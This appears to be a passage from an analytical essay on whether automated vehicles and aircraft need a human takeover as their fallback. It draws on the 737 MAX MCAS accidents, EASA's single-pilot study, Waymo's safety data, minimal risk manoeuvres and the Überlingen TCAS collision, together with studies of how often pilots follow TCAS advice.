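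### The 737 MAX

Boeing tested the crew's response in the 737 MAX, but to a simpler problem than the one crews later faced. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. As first delivered, it acted on a high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

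Because the autopilot was off, the three-second allowance did not apply. Boeing relied instead on general guidance for flight controls, which allows a manufacturer to assume that a pilot will act immediately to trim away a heavy force on the controls. According to the NTSB, Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended input and could counter it by moving the controls normally. It assumed that if the input continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. Boeing therefore rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic.

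Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. They saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate any of the faults that could cause this movement. One such fault, a false angle-of-attack reading, also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Before airline pilots could handle a runaway stabiliser, they had to recognise it amid warnings that the simulator pilots did not face.

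The NTSB used the preliminary accident reports to examine three flights in which crews met the fault. The first, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, landed safely. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the crew countered several nose-down inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the trim switches to cutout, put them back to normal, saw the problem return almost immediately, and moved them to cutout again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

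A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, on 29 October 2018, with the same false reading. Near the end of the flight, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed it back up each time until the last few inputs, which they only partly countered. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. For most of those six minutes, the crew did what one of Boeing's assumptions said they would do, trimming away the control force as it arose, but this could not be enough because MCAS kept activating again.

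Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a false reading and an instruction to leave the cutout switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor jumped to a reading 59 degrees above the right one. The crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them after the second nose-down input. The stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The data suggest that the switches were no longer at cutout about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

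The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, responded differently from each other and from what had been assumed. We cannot estimate from three flights how often trained crews would mishandle this failure, especially since investigators examined two of them because they crashed. But the flights do show that it was wrong to treat the probability as negligible. They also show that correcting a procedure does not necessarily correct the crew's response, since the Ethiopian crew had a manual that described the fault and still struggled to control the aircraft after using the switches.

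The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt describing a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what these crews experienced. A more severe rating would have imposed stricter safety requirements and probably made it harder to justify a design that one bad sensor could set off. The optimistic view of the pilots therefore weakened their protection against the failure occurring.

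In the first two of its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing, and then other manufacturers, recheck every assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response, this time considering all the alerts that could accompany the failure. The NTSB also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions. Two others concern tools that would direct a crew to the most urgent action, much as pilots already get collision-avoidance advice on which way to manoeuvre. HeraldNet also reported a suggestion that tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. The European Commission has proposed something similar for cars.

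None of this would abolish the credit for crew action. Supporters can fairly say that the method includes a test as well as an assumption, and that Boeing did the testing badly, so the remedy is a realistic test with ordinary crews and the full set of alarms. I think this is right about the MAX, but it assumes that adequate tests are available. In 2002 the joint study had called for better ways to validate human responses to failure. In 2019 the NTSB thought that more rigorous methods probably existed, but that certification didn't require them or commonly use them.

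### What the FAA has changed

Section 25.1309 and its guidance have changed since the accidents. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule published on 27 August, amends the airworthiness rules to standardise assessment criteria. Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) gives its effective date as 26 September and links it to four NTSB recommendations from three earlier accident investigations. A new edition of the advisory circular on system design and analysis, AC 25.1309-1B, followed on 30 August, according to a database kept by NIST, the US standards institute. Boeing used the 1988 edition in its assessment of the MAX.

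Common criteria should make it harder for two manufacturers to rate the same failure differently. They help less with estimating the crew's response in the safety calculation, which requires data from pilots. For autopilots, the FAA lists its circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) as active, and the pilot response delays in it are the ones the agency defended in 1968.

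### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

The aviation industry is exploring extended minimum-crew operations, which would rely more on each pilot. Two pilots would fly the take-off, landing and other critical phases of a long flight, but during cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

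Such a flight may need two takeovers in a row. If the autopilot fails, the pilot at the controls must take over. If that pilot has collapsed or fallen asleep, the aircraft must detect this and wake the other pilot, who then has to get to the controls, become fully alert and understand the situation. The three-second allowance covers a small part of the first takeover and none of the second.

EASA's *2nd Stakeholder Consultation Group Minutes* list separate work on risks in normal flight, the duration of sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), incapacitation of the pilot flying, and fatigue and boredom. The consortium also planned simulator experiments with and without system failures. The plan published by EASA describes the experiments as qualitative. They were meant to identify potential problem areas and had too few participants to estimate how often any hazard would occur. This was sensible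 for a first look, but it meant the experiments could reveal a reason for concern far more easily than show that the concept was safe.

Incapacitation is the hardest problem to work around. In a normal crew, the other pilot notices a colleague who slumps or stops answering. A lone pilot needs a machine to do this. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) reviewed possible detection methods for the study. In a journal commentary, *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) judged that sensors and algorithms for monitoring physical or cognitive incapacitation were either unavailable or not reliable enough. The two publications share an author, so they are not independent. Still, the difficulty is easy to believe, because a pilot confused after a minor stroke may blink, sit upright and move normally,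 which would satisfy the sort of check that UN Regulation No. 157 accepts for a driver.

Sleep is a problem for both pilots. Long-haul airlines already carry extra crew so that some can rest, and researchers have studied those flights. Simons and his co-authors say that the resulting data are not valid for predicting the effects of monotony, or of sleep and waking in flight, under the new arrangement. One difference is that a resting pilot on a long-haul flight with extra crew normally leaves two colleagues at the controls, whereas on a minimum-crew flight the pilot who has just woken may be the only fallback.

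A lone pilot also has nobody to check their work. In a hypothetical example, if each pilot misses one in 100 slow failures and their lapses are independent, both miss the same failure one time in 10,000, so removing one pilot makes a miss 100 times as likely. Real pilots share the same displays and get tired on the same night flight, so the second pilot adds less protection than this. A study with few participants could not measure how much less.

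EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as two-pilot operation. Its main concerns were incapacitation monitoring, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs. For example, a lone pilot cannot go to the toilet without leaving the controls unattended or waking a colleague.

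The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, took the report to mean that progress towards single-pilot airliners had stalled for the time being, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* went further and treated the findings as validating long-held concerns. EASA says only that equivalence has not been shown. That is a good reason to refuse approval, because whoever wants to remove a pilot bears the burden of proof, but it does not establish how much more dangerous single-pilot flights would be.

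The conclusion is also based on today's cockpit, and EASA wants new cockpit technology and further research before anyone explores whether the concept is feasible. A manufacturer that wanted to try again would need an aircraft that could detect that the only pilot awake was unfit. The aircraft would then have to fly safely, despite whatever had gone wrong and without relying on a human takeover, for the minutes the other pilot needed to become useful.

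## The view that the machine must reach safety without a takeover

Sceptics of the human fallback want cars to stay safe without a prompt takeover, as an aircraft must if it has to fly safely until a sleeping pilot is fit to help. Designers who meet that requirement have already solved much of the problem of doing without a takeover. Some people in the driving seat will always be asleep or absorbed in something when the request comes, and others will respond promptly but do the wrong thing. A system that depends on them will fail when they do. Paid supervisors can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not watching the road.

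A better machine would issue fewer takeover requests, but its operators would get less practice. In a hypothetical example, if requests became ten times rarer and operators became three times as likely to fail at each takeover, the number of failed takeovers would drop only to 30% of what it was.

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (University of York, 2026), Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues share the Safety Critical Systems Club's concern that people may override a machine that is behaving safely. Removing the takeover prevents this error, but the machine must then reach safety by itself every time. The sceptics are right only if it fails less often, or less badly, than people fail at takeovers.

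### Google's decision

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016 and now runs driverless taxis, originally planned to rely on drivers. In autumn 2012, it lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The employees merged by hand and switched the system on once they were settled in a lane. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them.

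The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but with the car travelling at 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. In a speech, Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, described other drivers texting and putting on make-up, and one who fell asleep at 90 km/h (Waymo, 2019). He said the sleeping driver led the company to end the project after a few weeks of testing. He dated the trial to early 2013, a few months later than the date in the company's first account.

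These drivers failed to supervise a Level 2 system, a task that Level 3 does not require of them. But Krafcik said the company also judged it unsafe to have drivers take over when an alert sounds, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, a Reuters report published by Arab News. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said.

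That is plausible, and Endsley and Kiris found something similar in their navigation task. But the company's accounts do not include how many takeovers there were, how long they took or how many went wrong. The accounts are good evidence that promises and cameras do not keep people watching a capable machine, because these volunteers had more reason than most drivers to pay attention. They are much weaker evidence about drivers whom the car monitors and warns. Waymo also made its choice because a car that needs no driver can carry people who cannot drive.

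### Recognising the limit

At Level 4, the machine must detect when it is leaving its operational design domain and respond safely. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to argue separately that the machine can do each, and to show that the transition out of the domain is safe.

Recognizing the limit can be difficult because it may combine several conditions, such as visibility, daylight and speed, and the car may have no sensor for some of them. In one of the York examples, a car may drive only in rain below a certain intensity. It cannot measure the intensity directly, so it relies on when its automatic wipers switch to rapid. This works because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit. Similarly, the designers of a drone that can cope with a steady wind of 15 km/h might set its limit at 12 km/h to allow for noisy readings and processing time.

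Readings that hover around the limit could make the machine switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Hawkins and colleagues suggest holding the "outside" state for a minimum period and leaning towards early recognition. But a developer cannot simply make the detector as cautious as possible, because every false alarm may produce an unnecessary stop, and stopping with nobody to take over carries its own risk.

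The York guidance requires developers to examine four cases: approaching the limit from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each case the machine may recognise the limit too early or too late, report a limit that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. Road tests can cover only part of a complicated boundary, so developers may also need simulation and analysis. Some limits arrive without warning. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a flash flood, which a vehicle cannot anticipate and avoid.

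### Brakes, steering and power

A car that recognises it has reached a limit must still be able to stop. In an ordinary car, the driver can brake and steer by muscle power if the powered assistance fails. A car without a driver needs a second way to brake and steer, with electricity to run it and a computer that still works well enough to control it.

Duplicating a part helps only if the two copies fail separately. Suppose that each of two braking systems fails once in 10,000 hours, and that the car stops within ten seconds of the first failure. If the failures are independent, the second system will fail during about one in 3.6 million of these stops. But if a shared power supply causes one in 100 first failures, the car loses both systems in one case in 100, which is 36,000 times as often. The evidence therefore has to cover shared causes, including wiring, software and water, as well as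 the failure rate of each part. The York paper assumes that developers already look for such causes at every level of the design. Developers can also disable parts on a test track, for instance by cutting the main power supply in a bend, and check that the backup stops the car. The car also has to test the backup regularly in service, because otherwise the backup could be broken for months before anyone needs it.

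### Choosing what to do

The car then needs a rule for choosing among minimal risk manoeuvres. It might stop in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder, take the next exit or continue slowly to a car park. Hawkins and colleagues call the whole set of rules a minimum risk strategy, which covers more than stopping. A submersible that has sunk too deep should rise to a depth it can handle. A satellite that loses contact with the ground turns its solar panels to the sun and listens for commands. The strategy can include handing control to a person where that is possible, so the York guidance does not rule out takeovers, though it lists many ways in which they go wrong.

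Developers following the guidance start by describing what lies outside the domain, with help from people who know the environment. They work out which situations there could be hazardous, including the ways a transition could go wrong, and choose a response that reduces the risk. They then have to produce a justification that the strategy is good enough and verification that the machine carries it out. Verification alone is insufficient because a car could pull over flawlessly in a thousand tests even if pulling over was the wrong response.

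The justification must also cover who accepts the risk. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers usually judge whether a risk is acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear it. If a car's sensors are failing, stopping in a live lane may suit its passengers but endanger a motorcyclist behind it. The guidance calls for developers to document and communicate the basis for accepting the risk, but leaves others to set the threshold for "sufficiently safe".

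Another weakness, which the York researchers admit, is that developers can analyse only those features of the outside world that they can imagine. People most want a human fallback in situations that nobody imagined.

### When a stop does harm

A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. In other cases, a car should stay where it has stopped. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, which is normally a better place to stop, and dragged her underneath it.

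Pulling over was a reasonable response to the situation the software had identified, but the software had misidentified the situation. A person who had felt the impact would probably have got out to look. A rule that a car must stay where it is after any collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would leave another car on the level crossing. No default position is safe everywhere, so choosing a safe manoeuvre depends on the machine's understanding of its surroundings, which a crash can damage. The machine may then have to regain awareness, as an operator does when taking over.

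A stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe for a city when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at darkened junctions or in traffic lanes. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire.

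Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and handled 7,000 dead lights on the day of a blackout (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the safest choice. A blackout brings many of these requests at once and can disrupt the mobile network that carries them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

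Following the York guidance would not necessarily have revealed this problem. The guidance covers work done before deployment and focuses on one machine at a time, so managing a deployed fleet is left to other processes. A developer could verify that each car stops correctly without considering what happens when 1,500 cars stop in the same evening.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues, as he has for four years, that SAE should set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He also distinguishes a car that simply pauses while it waits for remote help from one that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, which he would class as Level 4. The distinction matters because a car that pauses in a junction until a person answers still relies on a human fallback, even though that person is not in the car.

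### Landing without the pilot

An aircraft cannot pull over, so its nearest equivalent to a minimal risk manoeuvre is an automatic landing. Large airliners have been able to land themselves in fog for decades, but their crews choose the runway, prepare the aircraft and monitor the approach. Garmin's Autoland, available on some light aircraft and small turboprops, can land without a pilot's help if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length. It then announces the planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

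An automatic landing system can serve as a fallback without a takeover in one kind of emergency, when the pilot cannot fly but the aircraft is working properly. On Air France Flight 447, the pilots were conscious but the airspeed readings had failed, and an automatic landing system that relied on those readings would not have worked properly either. To replace the crew in both kinds of emergency, an airliner would need another reliable way to measure its speed and software that could determine which source was correct.

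The aircraft's backup must also work for much longer than a car's. A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours has about one chance in 3.6 million of failing during a ten-second stop, but one in 20,000 during a half-hour diversion to a runway.

### What Waymo's record adds

Defenders of the machine-only fallback can accept all of these cases and reply that the machine should be compared with people, who also stop in bad places and hit pedestrians. They can cite Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Per mile, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the average for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

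The company compiles these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the US regulator, and other researchers can download the data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by US insurers, also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. In Austin, where the sample was small, their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not make this comparison for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

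Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and less well equipped, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That explains at most some of the gap, because emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, and Waymo's largest reduction in crashes between vehicles is at junctions, where it reports 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction is only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, which make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't separate crashes in which a Waymo car hit somebody from those in which somebody hit it, so they don't show how often an unexpected stop contributed.

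Nobody on board took over during any of those miles, which is strong evidence that a car can do without a driver on the city streets where Waymo operates. It is only indirect evidence about the fallback, because a crash rate per mile does not show how often the cars reach their limits, or how often a Level 3 car issues a takeover request. Waymo's collision count includes cases in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not those in which an ambulance is stuck behind one. Koopman told Infobae that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. To judge the fallback, a regulator would want to know how many minimal risk manoeuvres the cars made, where they stopped and how long they stayed there.

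The figures also leave out motorways, where a stop is most dangerous, because Waymo's cars have driven few miles there. Tucson.com's *Data* reports that Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how the cars deal with construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to motorway construction. The pause was consistent with the sceptics' principle, under which a car that can't yet handle roadworks by itself should not drive where it may meet them. A taxi company can avoid motorways if it accepts some slower journeys, but somebody who had bought such a car for a motorway commute would probably want a steering wheel and permission to drive the car themselves.

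## The view that the human should stay in control and the machine advise

A commuter whose car has a steering wheel could keep driving, with a machine to help. People who favour this think takeovers go wrong because the designer let the operator leave the task. Operators who stay on the task don't have to turn their attention back to the road or work out what is happening. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment fits this view, since how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

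This view leads to two quite different arrangements. With an advisory system, the operator acts on the machine's alerts and recommendations. In supervised assistance, such as Level 2 driving, the operator watches the machine and corrects its mistakes. The operator must often notice those mistakes without an alert, which is much harder to keep up for an hour than responding to advice. Aviation has the longest record with advisory systems, because airliners have used them to prevent mid-air collisions since the early 1990s.

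### How TCAS II works

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe TCAS as the last layer of protection when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. Once a second, the onboard unit sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Their replies normally include their altitude. The unit works out each aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. It then projects the paths of its own aircraft and the other aircraft forward in straight lines and estimates the time until they are closest.

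If an aircraft's collision avoidance system predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but do not manoeuvre yet. The advisory gives them a head start that a driver reading a book in an automated car does not get.

If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The pilots hear a command such as "climb, climb" and see on a display which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. The software compares a climb with a descent, assuming in both cases that the pilot waits five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. It never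 advises a turn, because it measures bearings too imprecisely.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the lower transponder address keeps its selection and the other reverses. During the encounter, a unit can also strengthen a climb advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it to a descent. Pilots have to respond faster to a changed advisory than to the first, since only a few seconds may remain.

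For a level aircraft told to climb, the assumptions give a simple estimate:

height gained in feet ≈ 25 × (warning time − response time − 1.6)

Both times are in seconds. The 25 is 1,500 feet per minute converted to feet per second, and the 1.6 allows for the time the aircraft needs to reach that rate. With 25 seconds of warning, a pilot who responds in five seconds gains about 460 feet, and one who takes ten gains about 335. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, the software requires at least 400 feet of separation, so the slower pilot would fall short unless the other aircraft also moved away.

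This kind of advice still requires a takeover. An airliner in cruise is usually on autopilot, and a pilot who receives a resolution advisory should disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. But the advice shortens the understanding and deciding stages of the takeover. The pilots of Air France 447 had to diagnose their problem before they could choose a procedure, whereas a pilot told to climb can start climbing and find out why afterwards. A five-second allowance is therefore more believable here than it would be for an unexplained failure.

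Designers left the manoeuvre to the pilot because TCAS has no information about storms, terrain, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. The main argument for keeping pilots in control is that they have at least some of this information and can weigh it against the advice. That argument depends on pilots correctly judging which source to trust within a few seconds.

### Überlingen

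On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north at the same altitude, and their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had working TCAS. The German accident investigator, BFU, reconstructs what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

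One controller in Zurich was responsible for the airspace, moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and, for several minutes, his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict but could not reach him.

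Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. They pushed the nose down just as the two TCAS units issued their resolution advisories, which told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

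The controller could not see the advisories. He repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was on their left. The Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing was descending too, because its crew were following their own advisory. TCAS strengthened the advice in both cockpits, but this had no effect in the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after their first advisory, but another transmission overlapped with part of the message and the controller did not notice the report. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

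The BFU named the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the advisory as an immediate cause, alongside the controller's late instruction. But the crew had reasons to trust the controller. Their operations manual's description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. They had completed their TCAS training without simulator practice, because the available simulators lacked the equipment. Nothing in the cockpit showed what advice the other crew had received, so they had to infer that it was probably the opposite of their own. Looking outside would not have saved them, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots.

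Kuchar and Drumm explain why TCAS did not reverse its advice once both aircraft were descending. The Tupolev's unit had priority to start a reversal because it had the lower address. Until the last few seconds, it calculated separation as if the pilots were following its advice to climb, and the result was large enough that it did not start one. Giving the Boeing's unit priority would probably not have helped, because another condition blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout the encounter.

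### A rule that leaves little to judgement

Eight weeks after the collision, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, sent governments a letter titled *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). In it, ICAO noted that training objectives it had circulated in 1997 already told pilots to follow a resolution advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction. This correct guidance was in an attachment about training, while the Tupolev crew's manual contradicted it.

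The training objectives also explain why each crew cannot decide for itself whether to follow an advisory. Pilots who ignore one lose their own protection and restrict the choices open to the other aircraft's TCAS, which leaves the other crew worse protected than if they had met an aircraft with no TCAS.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, now requires pilots to respond at once, even against an air traffic control instruction, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's procedures also forbid manoeuvring in the direction opposite to an advisory and give priority to stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings.

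A pilot who obeys this rule is in control only in a narrow sense. She moves the controls and may refuse the advice if, for instance, the aircraft is about to stall, but in nearly every other case she must follow it. The rule is sensible because two crews who judge separately can both choose the same direction. It also weakens the argument that a human should weigh the advice, at least when time is short and another aircraft's safety depends on what the pilot does.

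European researchers also proposed changing the TCAS software to check whether its own aircraft was following the advice and to remove the 100-foot restriction. Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters in which one of two equipped aircraft did not follow its advisory. In the encounters where the proposal made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92%, prevented a near-collision in 22% and caused a new one in 2%. Europe now requires a version of TCAS that includes the change. More generally, an advisory system has to monitor how the operator responds to its advice.

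### How often pilots follow the advice

After the Überlingen collision, Lincoln Laboratory monitored TCAS around Boston by radar. Between June 2005 and January 2006 it recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. The software assumes that pilots respond to a climb advisory within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots did so in 13% of cases. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way.

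The problem is probably less serious than these figures suggest. In clear weather, American controllers may let pilots keep themselves apart by eye, including on approaches to parallel runways, and TCAS receives no information about these agreements. Kuchar and Drumm think this partly explains why Boston had about ten times as many advisories per flight hour as the busy airspace around European airports. Some pilots who moved in the opposite direction to the advisory had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they were safe.

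ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that such encounters can be visually misleading, particularly at night. EASA has cautioned that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they can see traffic. The European rule on advisories applies in all weather and every class of airspace.

When the danger is real, failing to follow the machine's advice raises the risk of an accident. In simulations of European airspace, TCAS cut the risk of a near-collision between two equipped aircraft to about 2% of its level without the system, provided both crews responded properly. If one crew did not respond, the remaining risk was 23%. If one crew failed to respond in one encounter in ten, the average remaining risk would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 23%, or about 4%, which is about twice the risk when both crews always respond.

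European figures are more recent but depend heavily on how compliance is defined. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 advisories from a year of radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation. Using a strict method, they compared each aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed threshold and found that 38% of pilots were complying after eight seconds and 55% after twelve.

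The strict method can fail a pilot who does everything right. For example, suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when it receives a climb advisory. If the pilot waits the permitted five seconds and then pulls up at a quarter of g, the aircraft will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds, well below the 1,200 threshold. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that checks whether the pilot has achieved what was physically possible in that time. By this method, the compliance rate after eight seconds was 55%, and another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak.

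The two methods differ most on opposite responses. FlightGlobal's account of the EUROCONTROL analysis put these at up to 22% for climb and descend commands, while the second method gives around 5%. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may over-count them, but want data from the aircraft to confirm it. Radar that updates every four seconds can time a five-second response only roughly. Even so, by either method, at most a third of pilots complied fully with climb and descend commands. Pilots also mishandled more than half of the strengthened and reversed advisories, which leave the least time to respond.

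Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. In a survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15% of advisories. The most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. The survey and the radar study probably measure different things, since a pilot who climbed a little late is unlikely to describe that as not following the advisory.

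Sometimes no advice can reach the crew. In two weeks of European airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found TCAS switched off, out of service or absent on 1.4% of flights. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. They believe most of those crews had selected the wrong mode, a mistake that is easy to miss because nearby traffic still appears on the display.

Pilots were not following TCAS advice well enough, and manufacturers have responded partly by automating some of the pilot's work. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes one function that prevents some alerts from arising and another that links TCAS to the autopilot, which can then fly the advised manoeuvre while the pilot supervises and may intervene. This should make responses faster and more consistent, but it also means that TCAS, the best-known advisory system in aviation, is becoming less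 advisory.

### What the evidence for advice must cover

The Tupolev crew under-relied on TCAS, meaning that they rejected advice that was right. A case near Boston in April 2005 shows the danger of over-reliance, which is following advice that is wrong. A crew followed an advisory to descend, then a stronger one, while an aircraft without TCAS also descended, presumably because its pilot was trying to avoid them by eye. TCAS reversed its advice only as the two aircraft passed each other, 0.3 nautical miles apart and within 100 feet vertically. Following the advice had kept the crew close to the other aircraft, but they had no reliable way of knowing that at the time.

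A developer has to show that the advice is correct, that it arrives in time and that the operator understands it. The operator must then follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. For advice that arrives in time and is understood,

P(right action) = P(advice right) × P(followed if right) + P(advice wrong) × P(rejected if wrong)

Suppose, with invented figures, that operators who use their own judgement follow 90% of right advice and reject half of wrong advice. Under a strict rule to obey, they follow 99% of right advice but reject only 10% of wrong advice. Count every rejection of wrong advice as a right action, although this overstates the operator's performance. If 99% of the advice is right, the rule raises the proportion of right actions from about 90% to 98%. If only 70% is right, the rule lowers it from 78% to 72%. The two policies give the same proportion of right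 actions when about 82% of the advice is right.

A rule like the one for TCAS therefore suits a narrow problem on which the machine is nearly always right. It would not suit a system that advises on, say, diagnosing unfamiliar failures, where the operator's judgement is supposed to add something. It would also be wrong to count a pilot as a safeguard against bad advice if she has been trained to obey it.

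An experiment on reliance has to give people both right and wrong advice, because a trial with only right advice cannot detect over-reliance. This is difficult when the system is rarely wrong. If one piece of advice in 100 is wrong, a participant who receives 20 will probably see no errors. Researchers can add more errors, but participants may then become more suspicious than real users would be. One compromise is to let people build trust over many correct cases and then test each person on a single error, but this takes many participants.

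Simulations that treat pilots as equally likely to respond in every encounter can also underestimate the risk of collision in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that existing simulations did this, and propose a model, built from radar recordings, in which the response depends on the encounter. For example, a crew may be much less likely than average to follow an advisory to climb if a controller is telling them to descend.

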